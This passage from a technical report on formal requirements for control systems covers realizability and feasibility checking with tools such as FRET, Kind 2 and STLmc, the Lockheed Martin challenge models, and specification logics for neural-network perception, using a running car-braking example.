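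Their first version had passed although it was incomplete. It specified when the aircraft changes mode but not that the aircraft otherwise stays in its current mode, so the aircraft could switch from wings to rotors without going through the modes in between. The team noticed this only when they looked at an example trace. They have since added a feature to FRET that generates such traces from the set of viable states, so engineers can see how a controller might satisfy realizable requirements.

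### Explaining why no controller exists

An engineer who is told that the requirements are unrealizable usually has a controller in mind that seems to work. Könighofer and colleagues explain the result with a counterstrategy, a rule for choosing inputs that defeats every controller. In an interactive game, the engineer chooses the controller's outputs and the program uses the counterstrategy to choose the inputs. The engineer always loses, but can see which requirement fails and try again with different outputs.

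In simpler cases there is a countertrace, a fixed sequence of inputs for which no outputs satisfy the requirements. For R1 and R2, a sign and a short gap at the same step form a countertrace. The rule that each output must equal the next input has none, because the inputs that make a controller break the rule depend on its last output. Könighofer and colleagues look for a countertrace first because it is easier to understand.

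They tested this on 17 variants of two hardware specifications in which they had planted faults. All 17 were satisfiable, so a consistency check would have missed the faults. Before computing the explanation, their program reduces the requirements to an unrealizable core. Removing requirements alone can make the game harder to follow, because fewer rules leave the player more moves to try, so the program also removes irrelevant outputs. The reduction eliminated 85% of the formulas on average. The program found countertraces in about 80% of the cases before the reduction and in all of them afterwards.

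To find the core, the program tries to discard large parts of the set at once and moves to smaller parts only when that fails. This took 1,660 seconds across the tests. Removing requirements one at a time took 31,470 seconds, although it was faster on a few tests.

The same program can help when the requirements allow a behaviour the engineer doesn't want. The engineer edits the unwanted trace to show the right outputs, and the program adds the edited trace as a new requirement. If the set is still realizable, the original set was incomplete and the addition fixes it. Otherwise, one or more existing requirements rule out the behaviour the engineer wants, and the core shows which ones are involved.

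A single core may not be enough for a repair. Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, in *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis*, give an example with three requirements:

- p₁: if the input is 0, the output is 1.
- p₂: if the input is 1, the output is 0.
- p₃: the output equals the input again and again, without end.

The minimal cores are {p₁, p₃} and {p₂, p₃}. An engineer who sees only the first might weaken p₁, but p₂ and p₃ would still conflict. The program therefore computes all the cores and looks for minimal sets of requirements to change that include at least one from each core. Here, the engineer can change either p₃ alone or both p₁ and p₂.

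*FCP* (2026), which describes a method for verifying artifacts written by language models, defines a conflict as a countertrace. Its developers also considered a simpler definition, which counts any trigger that cannot occur if all requirements hold. That definition produced dozens of false conflicts on a consistent specification for a bridge, because requirements often exclude situations on purpose. The earlier query for triggers that cannot coincide probably has the same problem. Searching for countertraces avoids these false alarms but misses sets of requirements that only a counterstrategy can defeat.

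### Assumptions about the inputs

A set of requirements may be unrealizable because it lacks an assumption, even if no requirement is wrong. Gacek and colleagues found such a case in a NASA flight-control system with four redundant computers. One requirement set the gain of an actuator command to 1 if a data link had failed. Another set it to 0 if the link reported that the component choosing the gain had failed. The two conflict when a failed link sends such a report. Neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who formalised them had noticed this conflict. Gacek and colleagues propose assuming that a failed link never sends this report. That makes the requirements compatible, but a broken link might well send false reports, so someone would have to check the assumption against the hardware.

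An assumption can easily be too weak. R1 and R2 remain unrealizable together even if an engineer assumes that the gap never closes while a sign applies or in the three steps after it, which is when the two requirements conflict. If a sign applies at step 0, the gap closes at step 5 and another sign applies at step 6, R2 keeps the speed at 15 or above from step 0 to step 11, but R1 requires 10 or below at step 5, 6 or 7. Extending the assumption from three steps to five makes the set realizable, because the car can then slow down as soon as the gap closes. This result depends on the car changing speed instantly, which the example car cannot do.

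Similarly, Pressburger and colleagues assumed a wind of at most 30 knots and expected the landing requirements to be unrealizable, because a strong tailwind would keep the ground speed above 20. The check passed because the aircraft could fly backwards through the air to cancel the wind. After they ruled that out, the requirements were unrealizable even with 16 steps. With a wind of at most 20 knots, 13 steps were enough, 12 to reduce the airspeed to zero and 1 to change mode.

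They also had to decide whether hover control was an input or an output. Treating it as an input made the set of requirements unrealizable, because a pilot might never select hover control, so they declared it an output. If a pilot selects it in the real aircraft, the verdict shows only that the pilot and the control system can comply together. Mavridou and colleagues found the opposite mistake in the flight-control system, where a requirement for the controller included only inputs. No controller can guarantee how its inputs behave, so the requirement was unrealizable by itself. It may have been an assumption wrongly listed as a requirement.

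Assumptions that are too strong are more dangerous because the check passes. If two assumptions contradict each other, no input satisfies both, so any set of requirements is realizable. Könighofer and colleagues note that replacing any assumption with "false" makes an unrealizable set realizable, so their program treats the assumptions as correct and suggests changes only to the requirements. A consistency check on the assumptions alone finds outright contradictions.

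A realizability check does not find assumptions that the controller itself can break. For example, if the gap depends on the car's speed, as it does on a real road, the controller has some influence over whether the gap closes near a sign. It can break the assumption that this never happens by driving up to the vehicle ahead while a sign applies, which releases it from every requirement that follows. The set then counts as realizable, but for a reason nobody intended. Assumptions are well-separated from the requirements if no controller can force them to fail. According to Katis, the specification tool Spectra checks for well-separation and vacuity, but it handles only systems with finitely many states. FRET handles unbounded numbers but does not check for well-separation.

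Even sound assumptions can fail in operation. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes an algorithm that weakens the assumptions until they fit the trace that violated them, and searches for realizable versions of the specification. In two of the case studies, a lift and a traffic system, every version the algorithm explored was realizable.

### When to check for realizability

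Early in a project, engineers have good reasons to check only for consistency. They don't need to know which signals are inputs or what they can assume about those inputs. An "unsat" result holds whatever they decide later, whereas "unrealizable" may mean only that they haven't written down their assumptions yet.

Gacek and colleagues argue that a consistency check cannot be trusted because it considers only some environment, not all of them. Their evidence is strong, since the faults in the microwave and the pump both passed a consistency check. Finding missing assumptions is often the main benefit of a realizability check, so the complaint about them is weaker than it sounds. Engineers found the conflict over the failed data link only because the check considered an input they had not thought of. Running time is not much of an obstacle for small sets either. Of the 20 components, 17 took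 less than a second, one took 1.8 seconds, and two reached the 1,000-second limit. Engineers should therefore run the realizability check as soon as they know which signals the controller sets, and use the consistency check before that.

A realizable specification can still lead to a bad controller. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a program that generates robot control software from GR(1) specifications. After the realizability check, the program checks each generated controller for deadlocks, violations of the communication protocol and states from which the robot can no longer reach its goal. A learned controller needs at least as much checking, because training, unlike synthesis, does not guarantee that the controller satisfies the specification.

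Besides a verdict, Kind 2 produces a run that ends in a deadlock and a set of conflicting requirements, as Larraz and Tinelli (2022) describe in *Realizability Checking of Contracts with Kind 2*. *Plenty to FRET About* reports that the developers of a dressing robot used it to find and repair conflicts, then ran the check again because a change can create a new conflict elsewhere. They checked each category of requirements separately, which can miss conflicts between categories that share an output. FRET also ignores probabilities during the check. It treats a requirement that something must hold with a probability of at least 95% as a requirement that it must always hold, so a conflict that FRET reports may not exist in the original requirements.

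## Physical feasibility: checking requirements against hybrid dynamics

A requirement set can pass every logical check and still be impossible for the machine to meet. The set is physically feasible only if some trace satisfies it and obeys the machine's dynamics and actuator limits. Feasibility usually depends on the machine's starting state. *Collaborative design of fault diagnosis and fault tolerance control under nested signal temporal logic specifications* (2025) therefore defines a formula as satisfiable from a given state if some allowed control signal produces a trace that satisfies it.

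Suppose the gap closes to 20 metres while the example car is driving at 30. R1 requires a speed of 10 or less within two seconds. The strongest braking command is −8, so the speed can fall only to 22 and then to 14, and no controller can satisfy R1. From 26, full braking lowers the speed to 18 and then to 10. The car can meet R1 only if its speed is at most 26 when the gap reaches 20 metres.

A solver can find this only if its input describes the car. For each step t from 0 to 64, the tool adds

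vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + uₜ and −8 ≤ uₜ ≤ 3

to the unrolled requirements. With v₀ = 30 and d₀ = 20, the solver returns "unsat". A minimal core contains the two starting values, R1 at step 0, and the speed rule and braking limit for the first two steps. The acceleration limit is not in the core, so engineers can see that the deadline conflicts with the brakes.

Without the starting values, the solver would return "sat" with a trace that never triggers R1. Engineers have to choose the situations to check, such as a short gap at the highest speed the car may reach.

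An "unsat" result here, unlike one from a consistency check, holds only for cars whose brakes are no stronger than the model's. Engineers should use the most generous limits they can justify when showing that a requirement is impossible, and the worst conditions in which it applies when showing that it is feasible. For example, if rain reduces the maximum braking to 5, the highest speed from which the car can meet R1 falls from 26 to 20.

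### Repairing R1

The simplest repair is a longer deadline. Three seconds of full braking reduces the speed from 30 to 6, so changing F[0,2] to F[0,3] is enough.

Triggering the rule earlier helps only if the deadline is also longer, because the two seconds start when the rule triggers. One version is d ≤ 40 → F[0,3](v ≤ 10). If the gap shrinks by less than 20 metres per second, this rule triggers at least one second before the gap reaches 20 metres. But it gives no extra warning when another car cuts in at 18 metres.

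Engineers can also require the car to stay at 26 or below, provided that it starts there. If they instead add the speed to the trigger, as in "if d ≤ 20 and v ≤ 26", the car can satisfy the formula from any speed, but only because the formula doesn't require braking above 26. The controller could then learn to avoid braking by driving at 27.

Even if R1 is feasible, it may not prevent a collision. While braking from 26 to 10 in two seconds, the car covers about 36 metres. If the vehicle 20 metres ahead is stationary, the car hits it while complying with R1. The running example does not show this because it treats the gap as an input. In a more realistic model, the gap shrinks by the distance the car covers and grows by the distance the vehicle ahead covers.

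The plant also affects what engineers must assume about the inputs. R1 and R2 were realizable under the earlier assumption that no short gap occurs during a minimum-speed sign or in the five steps after it, but that assumption is enough only if the car can change speed instantly. The example car's command takes effect only at the next step, so the car must already be driving at 15 or more when a sign appears. After slowing to 10 for a short gap, it needs two steps to get back above 15, so engineers must also assume that no sign appears in the two steps after a short gap. Even then, the car has to keep its speed between 15 and 18 while the road is clear, because from a higher speed it would take too long to slow down and recover.

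### A robot with an impossible deadline

*A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) gives a similar example in continuous time. A robot must reach a region within 2 seconds and stay there for at least 8. The region begins at 25 metres on both axes, and the robot starts at 20 on one and 18 on the other. On each axis, its initial speed is 1 metre per second, it can accelerate by 1 metre per second squared, and its top speed is 2 metres per second. It covers at most 1.5 metres per axis in the first second and 2 in the next, which leaves it at least 1.5 metres short on one axis and 3.5 on the other. It needs at least 3.75 seconds to reach the region, so the deadline is at least 1.75 seconds too early.

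Malik compared two automatic repairs. The first was his reimplementation of the method from *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, which represents the robot and the formula as linear constraints at fixed time steps, here 0.2 seconds apart. This repair took about a second and changed the formula to F[3.8,10] G[3.8,10], which cut the required stay from 8 seconds to 6.2.

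The robot's path also violated the new formula. At one sample the robot was at 25 metres, drifting backwards at 0.1 metres per second while accelerating forwards. Halfway to the next sample it was at 24.995 metres, just below the limit, and by the next sample it was back at 25. The check missed this violation because it looked only at the samples. The samples met the limit with almost no margin, so the condition that Fainekos and Pappas give for trusting samples did not hold. According to Malik, most of the paths the method produced in his drone benchmarks also violated their formulas in continuous time.

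Malik's own method, which uses no time steps, assumes that a controller can close the distance to a target at a certain rate. It uses that rate to convert every time limit into a distance. The whole formula then becomes a single number, calculated from the starting state, and is feasible if that number is not negative. The calculation took about 0.0002 seconds and kept the 8-second stay.

The method is quick but very cautious. It extended the deadline by 14.6 seconds, more than eight times the necessary amount. For this robot, the calculation omits the current speed and the acceleration limit. It assumes that a controller can achieve the chosen rate given both, so someone has to check the resulting path separately, as Malik did. A negative number does not prove that a requirement is impossible. In one of Malik's examples, the method rejects a requirement that a machine could meet by standing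 still.

Two other papers on repair, *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) and *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026), use Pareto optimality, which means that no requirement can get closer to its original form without another moving further from its own.

### A hybrid automaton as solver input

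The example car follows one rule at every step. Engineers describe plants that switch between modes with hybrid automata. Yu, Lee and Bae, in *STLmc*, use two connected rooms, each with a heater, of which only one may run at a time. The automaton has these parts:

- The modes are "both off", "only the first on" and "only the second on".
- The flow of each mode is a set of differential equations for the two temperatures. If both rooms are at 20 degrees, the first cools by about 0.29 degrees per time unit with the heaters off, and warms by about 1.2 with its own heater on.
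- The invariant of each mode limits the temperatures at which the system may remain in it.
- A jump changes the mode. Its guard says when the jump may happen, and its reset gives the values afterwards. For example, when both heaters are off and the first room has cooled to 17 degrees, its heater may switch on, and both temperatures stay the same.
- Initially both heaters are off and both rooms are between 18 and 22 degrees.

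A solver treats a trace of this automaton as a chain of segments. Each segment has variables for its mode, its start and end times, and the temperatures at both ends. The flow relates the temperatures at the two ends, and the invariant must hold throughout the segment. Where two segments meet, either a guard holds and the reset gives the next starting values, or the system stays in the same mode and the temperatures carry over.

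### Checking STL in continuous time

The STLmc program takes an automaton, an STL formula and three numbers: a threshold ε for the satisfaction margin, a time bound, and a limit N on the number of change points. A change point is a moment when the mode changes or when some part of the formula switches between true and false. The program then searches for a violation:

1. It makes the formula stricter by ε. With ε = 1, the rule inside R1 becomes d ≤ 21 → F[0,2](v ≤ 9), which triggers earlier and requires a lower speed.
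2. It writes constraints for a trace that has one change point, obeys the automaton and violates the stricter formula.
3. It passes the constraints to an SMT solver. If the solver returns "sat", the trace is a counterexample.
4. If the solver returns "unsat", the program allows one more change point and tries again, until it reaches N.

The program needs to evaluate a formula at only finitely many moments, even though time is continuous. Every part of the formula keeps its truth value between two consecutive change points, so one evaluation covers the whole interval. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* page explains that this requires the number of changes in a bounded time to be finite. Nested parts have their own change points. If v ≤ 10 first becomes true at 4.7 seconds, F[0,2](v ≤ 10) becomes true at 2.7 seconds. The method also splits each formula into parts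 that depend on separate segments of the trace, which simplifies the translation into arithmetic.

The times of the change points are variables, and the solver assigns their values. A fixed grid of samples missed the moment when Malik's robot left its region. In STLmc, that moment is a change point because a comparison in the formula becomes false then.

If the search finds no counterexample, every trace of the model within the time bound and with at most N change points has a margin of at least ε. A trace with more changes could still violate the formula. The time bound does not limit the number of changes, since a signal can oscillate around a threshold any number of times in one mode. A counterexample has a margin of ε or less, which may still be positive, so it may satisfy the original formula.

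Yu and colleagues tested the program on batteries, water tanks, cars, a railroad gate, thermostats, an oscillator, a docking spacecraft and a moving vehicle. For five of these they used three versions with different dynamics, and they checked three formulas on each version:

| Dynamics | Limit N | Time bound | Formulas | Confirmed | Counterexample | Time per formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
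| Linear | 20 | 20 to 40 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 2.7 to 559 s |
| Polynomial | 10 | 10 to 25 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 2.6 to 185 s |
| Differential equations | 5 | 5 to 25 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 3.3 to 856 s |

Of the 35 counterexamples, 34 needed five change points or fewer and the other needed eight, so a search with a low limit on change points can find many faults. It is much less useful for guaranteeing that there are none, because a heater that switches a few times while the formula's comparisons change soon uses up five change points.

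The models with differential equations needed a two-stage search. The program first replaced each flow and invariant with a true-or-false variable and looked for sequences of modes and comparisons that could violate the formula. It then checked, on 25 processor cores in parallel, whether the equations allowed each sequence. One thermostat formula took 819 seconds to confirm because the program had to rule out 3,580 sequences. The program found a counterexample to another after 15 seconds.

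STLmc checks whether all traces satisfy a formula, but engineers can also use it to check feasibility. They let the command take any value within its limits and use STLmc to check the negation of the requirement. A counterexample is a trace that meets the requirement or misses it by at most ε. If there is no counterexample, every trace within the bounds fails the requirement by at least ε.

### Equations that solvers can only approximate

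If the solutions of the flow equations are linear or polynomial, ordinary SMT solvers such as Z3 and Yices can exactly decide the constraints for a fixed N. For other differential equations, the problem is undecidable in general, partly because their solutions can include functions such as sine, and no algorithm can decide every formula that combines arithmetic with sine.

If the number of mode changes is unlimited, it is undecidable whether a hybrid automaton can reach a given state, even when every variable changes at a constant rate in each mode. Limiting the number of changes removes this difficulty but not the separate one with sine.

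For such equations, STLmc uses the solver dReal, which allows a small error δ. Gao, Avigad and Clarke laid the theoretical basis for this in 2012. The solver starts with a box that contains all possible values of the variables. It cuts away parts where the constraints cannot hold and splits the rest into smaller boxes. If nothing is left, it returns "unsat", which proves that the original constraints have no solution. Otherwise, it eventually finds a box so small that its values satisfy the constraints to within δ, and returns "δ-sat".

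For example, suppose the gap closes while the car is driving at 26.0005. Full braking slows the car to 10.0005, so R1 fails. With δ = 0.001, the value Yu and colleagues used, the solver may still return "δ-sat", because the speed satisfies v ≤ 10.001.

In a feasibility check, "unsat" proves that the requirement is impossible in the model, but "δ-sat" might describe a trace that narrowly misses the requirement. To guard against this, engineers can tighten the requirement slightly before the search and then simulate the resulting trace. When the solver is looking for violations, "unsat" proves that there are none within the bounds, and "δ-sat" may be a false alarm. That error is safe in verification, but in a feasibility check it can make an impossible requirement look possible.

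Another approach is to calculate sets of states instead of individual traces. In *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues check formulas on a sequence of sets that contain every state the system can reach at each time. Exact sets are usually impossible to compute, so the tools use larger ones. If the formula holds for the larger sets, it holds for the system, but a failure may come from states that the system never reaches.

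Such sets can also prove that a requirement is infeasible. Starting at 30, the example car can reach any speed from 22 to 33 after one second and any speed from 14 to 36 after two. Neither range includes 10, so no command sequence can satisfy R1.

### Ten models from Lockheed Martin

How far these methods get with industrial designs is clearest from the set of ten challenge problems that Lockheed Martin published to test formal tools. Each one has requirements in plain English and a model in Simulink, a program in which engineers build systems from graphical blocks. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, translated the requirements with FRET and used the model checker Kind 2, with a limit of two hours, to test whether the models satisfied them:

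| Model | Blocks | Requirements | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor monitor | 479 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Autopilot state machine | 279 | 13 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Signal integrator | 45 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Control loop regulators | 271 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Drone guidance | 355 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Neural network | 699 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Control surface allocation | 75 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
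| Aircraft with autopilot | 1,357 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Airspeed warning | 141 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotation matrices | 97 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The team formalised 69 of the 74 requirements. Two of the other five were unclear even to the team's control engineer, one was trivial, and one was outside the scope of the team's model. The fifth contained a condition that had to persist for 10 seconds, which FRET could not express at the time. Kind 2 could analyse 64 of the 69, of which it proved 23, refuted 23 and left 18 undecided.

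The kinds of blocks in a model affected whether Kind 2 could decide its requirements more than the number of blocks did. The allocation model has only 75 blocks, but it inverts matrices, and Kind 2 decided none of its requirements. SMT solvers usually cannot handle trigonometric functions, exponentials or logarithms, and they have trouble with square roots. They also don't support matrices, so the team had to write a requirement about one 3 × 3 matrix as nine requirements. Because Kind 2 works in discrete steps, the team replaced continuous-time blocks with discrete versions.

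For some difficult blocks, the team substituted simpler descriptions. They replaced x = √y with the conditions x · x = y and x ≥ 0, which helped prove two more requirements for the airspeed warning. They replaced the cosine with any value between −1 and 1. A proof that uses this replacement is still valid, but a counterexample may not be, and one counterexample relied on the incorrect value cos(0) = 0. Some of the six refutations for the rotation matrices may therefore be false.

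The aircraft model matters most for physical feasibility because it includes the aeroplane's motion and the wind. Kind 2 settled all eight requirements that concerned only the roll autopilot, each in under a second. It could not analyse any of the five that concerned the whole aircraft, because the aircraft model contains signals that depend on each other within the same time step. The commercial tool Simulink Design Verifier could not decide those five either.

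One refutation exposed what the team believes is a design fault. If the roll angle exceeds 30 degrees when the pilot switches on roll hold, the autopilot should aim for 30 degrees on the same side. In the counterexample, the roll angle was −90 degrees but the target was 0. The model had stored the angle from the step before roll hold came on.

The neural network is a predictor, so it has no plant. It has two hidden layers, calculates one number z from two inputs x and y, and comes with a table of reference values. One of its four requirements is that, for 200 seconds, z must be within 0.01 of the reference value whenever x and y match a table entry. Neither Kind 2 nor Simulink Design Verifier returned an answer for any of the four requirements.

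Checking this requirement may not take a solver. The network has no memory, so running it once on every row of the table should be enough. But the requirement doesn't cover inputs between the rows, where a badly trained network could return anything.

### Checking a trained network

The Lockheed Martin study tests finished designs, while the braking calculation asks what any design could do. The difference in the solver's input is how it treats the command u:

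| Question | Command u | What the solver looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Can the plant meet the requirements in this situation? | Free within its limits | A trace that complies |
| Can some controller meet them whatever the inputs? | A choice that depends on the inputs so far | A rule for choosing u that always complies |
| Does this trained network meet them? | Fixed by the network's formula | A trace that violates a requirement |

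Training cannot help if the requirements are infeasible in a situation that can occur. Even when they are feasible, a given network may fail them, especially if they leave little room for error. At 26, the car can meet R1 only by braking at exactly −8 twice in a row. A network that commands −7.9 both times ends at 10.2 and fails. At 24, an average command of −7 is enough. Engineers should therefore check feasibility with some slack before training a controller, for instance by requiring a positive satisfaction margin.

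Checking the network itself is usually harder because its formula has many cases. A common type of unit outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs, which gives the solver two cases. Ten such units give up to 1,024 combinations at one step and about a billion over three steps. Solvers can skip most of them, but the number grows quickly with the size of the network and the length of the trace.

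Testing avoids this problem because it only has to run the network. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations in Simulink Models* (Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2019) compares testing with model checking on a benchmark that overlaps with the Lockheed Martin problems. The test program searches for inputs that bring the model closer to violating a requirement. It can handle any type of block but can never show that no violation exists. The paper concludes that the two approaches complement each other.

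A feasibility check can also help explain a failed test. Suppose a trained network violates R1 in a simulation. Engineers can give the solver the same starting speed and inputs, but leave the command free. If the car was driving at 30 when the gap closed, the solver returns "unsat", and the engineers have to change the requirement, the brakes or the speed limit. If it was driving at 24, the solver returns a sequence of commands that would have worked, which they can use as a training example.

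## What a specification language must express for learned components

The running example assumes that the gap d is known. In many cars, a neural network estimates it from camera images, and requirements for such a network are harder to write than R1. The neural-network predictor from Lockheed Martin came with a table of reference values, but a network that detects pedestrians has no table of all possible images, and nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" as a formula over pixels.

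*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries to define "pedestrian" in first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "for some" to the usual connectives. An object counts as a pedestrian if it has two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, and the limbs join the torso. The difficulty remains, because "leg" and "head" are about as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian".

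Most specification languages for perception therefore use a predicate such as pedestrian(y), and leave it to a simulator, or a person who labels images, to decide when it is true. Consider a car that parks itself. For each camera frame, its detector returns a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a confidence value between 0 and 1. Requirements for this car involve seven kinds of statement:

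| Need | Example | Can plain STL state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of objects | G ∀i (pedestrian(i) → distance(i) ≥ 2) | Only up to a fixed number |
| Ground truth beside the estimate | G(−1 ≤ d_est − d ≤ 1) | Yes, if the trace records both |
| Confidence values | G(conf ≥ 0.9 → F[0,1](v ≤ 0)) | Yes, for a fixed list of objects |
| Occasional errors | G(not ok → G[1,9] ok) | Yes |
| Comparison of two inputs | for all images x, x′: dist(x, x′) ≤ δ → N(x) = N(x′) | No |
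| Operating conditions | G(odd → deviation ≤ 0.2) | Yes |
| Probability | P(G(d ≥ 2)) ≥ 0.99 | No |

G without an interval covers the whole trace. The proposition "ok" is true when the detector made no error in the current frame, and "odd" is true while the car is in its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for. N(x) is the network's output for image x.

STL formulas refer to a fixed list of signals, but the number of pedestrians changes from frame to frame. For the example in the table, the trace can record the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and the formula becomes G(nearest ≥ 2). This fails when a formula follows one object through time, as in "every pedestrian detected now is still detected in each of the next ten frames", because the nearest pedestrian may be a different person from one frame to the next. Engineers can also reserve 20 slots in the trace and repeat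 the formula for each, but then the requirement doesn't cover a 21st pedestrian.

A formula can refer to ground truth only if the trace records it. A simulator records both the true gap and the estimate, but a car on the road has only the estimate. R1 therefore splits into two requirements, one on the whole car that uses the true gap and one on the controller alone that uses the estimate. If the detector puts a vehicle at 25 metres when it is at 18, the controller can satisfy the second requirement while the car violates the first.

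Confidence values are ordinary numbers, but using them to trigger a requirement is risky because the learned component's output then partly determines whether the requirement applies to it. The example in the table requires the car to stop if the detector reports a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.9. A detector that never reports a confidence above 0.89 makes this requirement vacuous.

The formula for occasional errors allows one error in any ten frames. To allow three errors in any 30 frames, a plain STL formula has to rule out all 27,405 combinations of four errors in each window. It's much easier to add a signal that counts the errors in the last 30 frames and require it to stay at 3 or below.

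An STL formula is true or false on a single trace, so STL cannot express the other two needs, perturbation robustness and probability. Perturbation robustness compares the network's outputs on two inputs, and usually only one of them occurs in the trace. Probability belongs to a distribution of traces, so no single trace can satisfy or violate a probabilistic requirement. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, note that aviation standards are often probabilistic, such as a limit on deaths per 100,000 flight hours.

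### A logic of events

*Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a logic tested on two applications from FOCETA, a European research project. The logic does not cover what happens inside the network, because nobody knows how the values of individual neurons relate to the objects in an image. A trace is a sequence of states, and each state is a set of facts. One state might contain time(12.4), stopped(ego) and id(stop_sign, 0.93), where "ego" is the car itself. The number of facts can differ between states, so a frame can contain any number of objects.

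The grammar is:

φ ::= true, or false, or p(x₁, …, xₙ), or ¬φ, or φ ∧ φ, or φ ∨ φ, or φ S φ, or ⊖φ, or ∃x φ, or ∀x φ, or e ∼ e

In this grammar, p is a type of fact, e is an arithmetic expression, and ∼ is a comparison such as < or =. Both temporal operators look backwards. ⊖φ holds if there is a previous state and φ held there. φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") holds if ψ held at some state up to now and φ has held at every state after it. An outer G requires the formula to hold after every prefix of the trace, so a monitor can detect any violation at a definite moment. The logic cannot express an "eventually" that has no deadline, but Bensalem and colleagues accept this limit because real requirements usually have one.

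The operators have no time intervals. Time is a fact like any other, and formulas compare time stamps. The rule for red lights, with brackets added, is:

G ∀t₁ ((time(t₁) ∧ ¬stopped(ego)) → ¬∃t₂ (¬stopped(ego) S (sensed(red_light) ∧ time(t₂) ∧ t₁ − t₂ > 1)))

If the car is moving now and sensed a red light at any moment more than a second ago, it must have stopped at some point since that moment. In STL, roughly the same rule is G(red → F[0,1] stopped). STL is easier to read for deadlines on a fixed set of signals.

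The gain comes with objects. The basic requirement for the parking car's detector is:

∀y ∈ Obj ((pedestrian(y) ∧ distance(y) ≤ X) → ∃z ∈ Detected (detected_ped(z) ∧ |position(z) − position(y)| ≤ ε))

Obj contains the real objects and Detected contains the objects on the detector's list. The formula requires that, for every real pedestrian within X metres, the detector report a pedestrian within ε of the true position. It does not limit false alarms. A detector that reports pedestrians on a fine grid across the whole car park satisfies the formula but keeps the car from ever moving. A second requirement, that every detected pedestrian be close to a real one, would prevent this.

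Bensalem and colleagues allow at most one faulty frame in X frames (a different X) by requiring that if that formula, φ₁, fails now, it held in each of the previous X − 1 frames. This requirement is too strict at the start of a trace, because a formula beginning with ⊖ is false when there is no previous frame. With X = 10, a single error in frame 4 violates the requirement, since only three frames came before it. Requiring "no error t frames ago" instead of "correct t frames ago" fixes this.

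For operating conditions, they require the car to stay within, for example, 0.2 metres of its planned path while it is in its design domain. They define the deviation at time t as the largest deviation up to t. A car that slides half a metre off its path in snow, outside its design domain, therefore violates the requirement as soon as it re-enters the domain, even if it is back on the path. The current deviation would be a better measure.

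The second application is a pump that controls the depth of a patient's anaesthesia. Let x be the concentration of the sedative where it takes effect. The pump must inject more if x is below the range for the required sedation level, less if x is within the range, and nothing if x is above it. For the five sedation levels in the paper, STL could state these rules as well.

Two further formulas describe the patient. Without an injection, the concentration decays from its value x′ at an earlier time t′:

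x = x′ · e^((t′ − t)/τ)

During an injection it should rise towards a saturation level s, but the printed formula is:

x = x′ + (s − x′) · e^((t′ − t)/τ)

With x′ = 2 and s = 6, this starts at 6 and falls towards 2. The intended formula was probably x = s + (x′ − s) · e^((t′ − t)/τ), which starts at 2 and rises towards 6.

The printed formula is also inconsistent. "Since" includes the present moment, so the formula applies with t′ = t and x′ = x, which requires x to equal s. The formula applies to every sedation level, not just the required one, so x would have to equal several saturation levels at once while the pump is injecting. A consistency check could find this conflict without evaluating an exponential, because the exponent is zero when t′ = t. The two patient formulas are assumptions about the plant rather than requirements for the pump.

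### An implication under "there exists"

The same paper's formula (4), for perturbation robustness, has a more instructive fault. The criticisms of the formulas above and the analysis below are this report's own. The University of Liverpool's repository lists the preprint as the accepted manuscript of Bensalem and colleagues' conference paper, though the typeset version could differ.

The requirement in English is that if an input contains a pedestrian, the detection stays the same under any perturbation of size δ or less. With shorter names, the formula in the preprint is:

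G ∀x, x′ ∈ Input, ∃y, y′ ∈ Detected, detected_ped(y) ∧ d(x, x′) ≤ δ → pedestrian(y′)

By the usual convention, ∧ binds more tightly than →, so the "if" part is "y is a detected pedestrian and the two images are close". The formula is true if some y makes this part false, and any detected object that is not a pedestrian does so. Suppose a frame shows a pedestrian and a parked car, and changing one pixel makes the detector stop detecting the pedestrian. The formula still holds, because y can be the parked car.

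In an empty car park, there is no detected object to choose, so the formula fails even if the detector is right on every image. Moving the brackets so that only d(x, x′) ≤ δ is the "if" part doesn't help, because the formula then requires the detector to find a pedestrian in every frame.

The tautology from the survey by Dokhanchi and colleagues, F[0,30](v > 100 → G[0,20](v > 100)), contains the same mistake, because F is a "there exists" over time. Formula (4) isn't a tautology, because it is false for the empty car park, so a validity check would not catch the mistake. The replacement test from the section on vacuity would catch it on a trace that contains a parked car, because the formula still holds when pedestrian(y′) is replaced by "false".

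A repair has to use "for every" for y, and link each detected object to the image in which the detector found it:

∀x, x′ ∈ Input, ∀y ∈ Detected(x): (detected_ped(y) ∧ d(x, x′) ≤ δ) → ∃y′ ∈ Detected(x′) (detected_ped(y′) ∧ |position(y′) − position(y)| ≤ ε)

This version compares the detector only with itself, so a detector that misses the pedestrian in both images satisfies it. The requirement therefore has to be used together with φ₁. Robustness requirements like this one can also conflict with one another.

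### Logics for video frames

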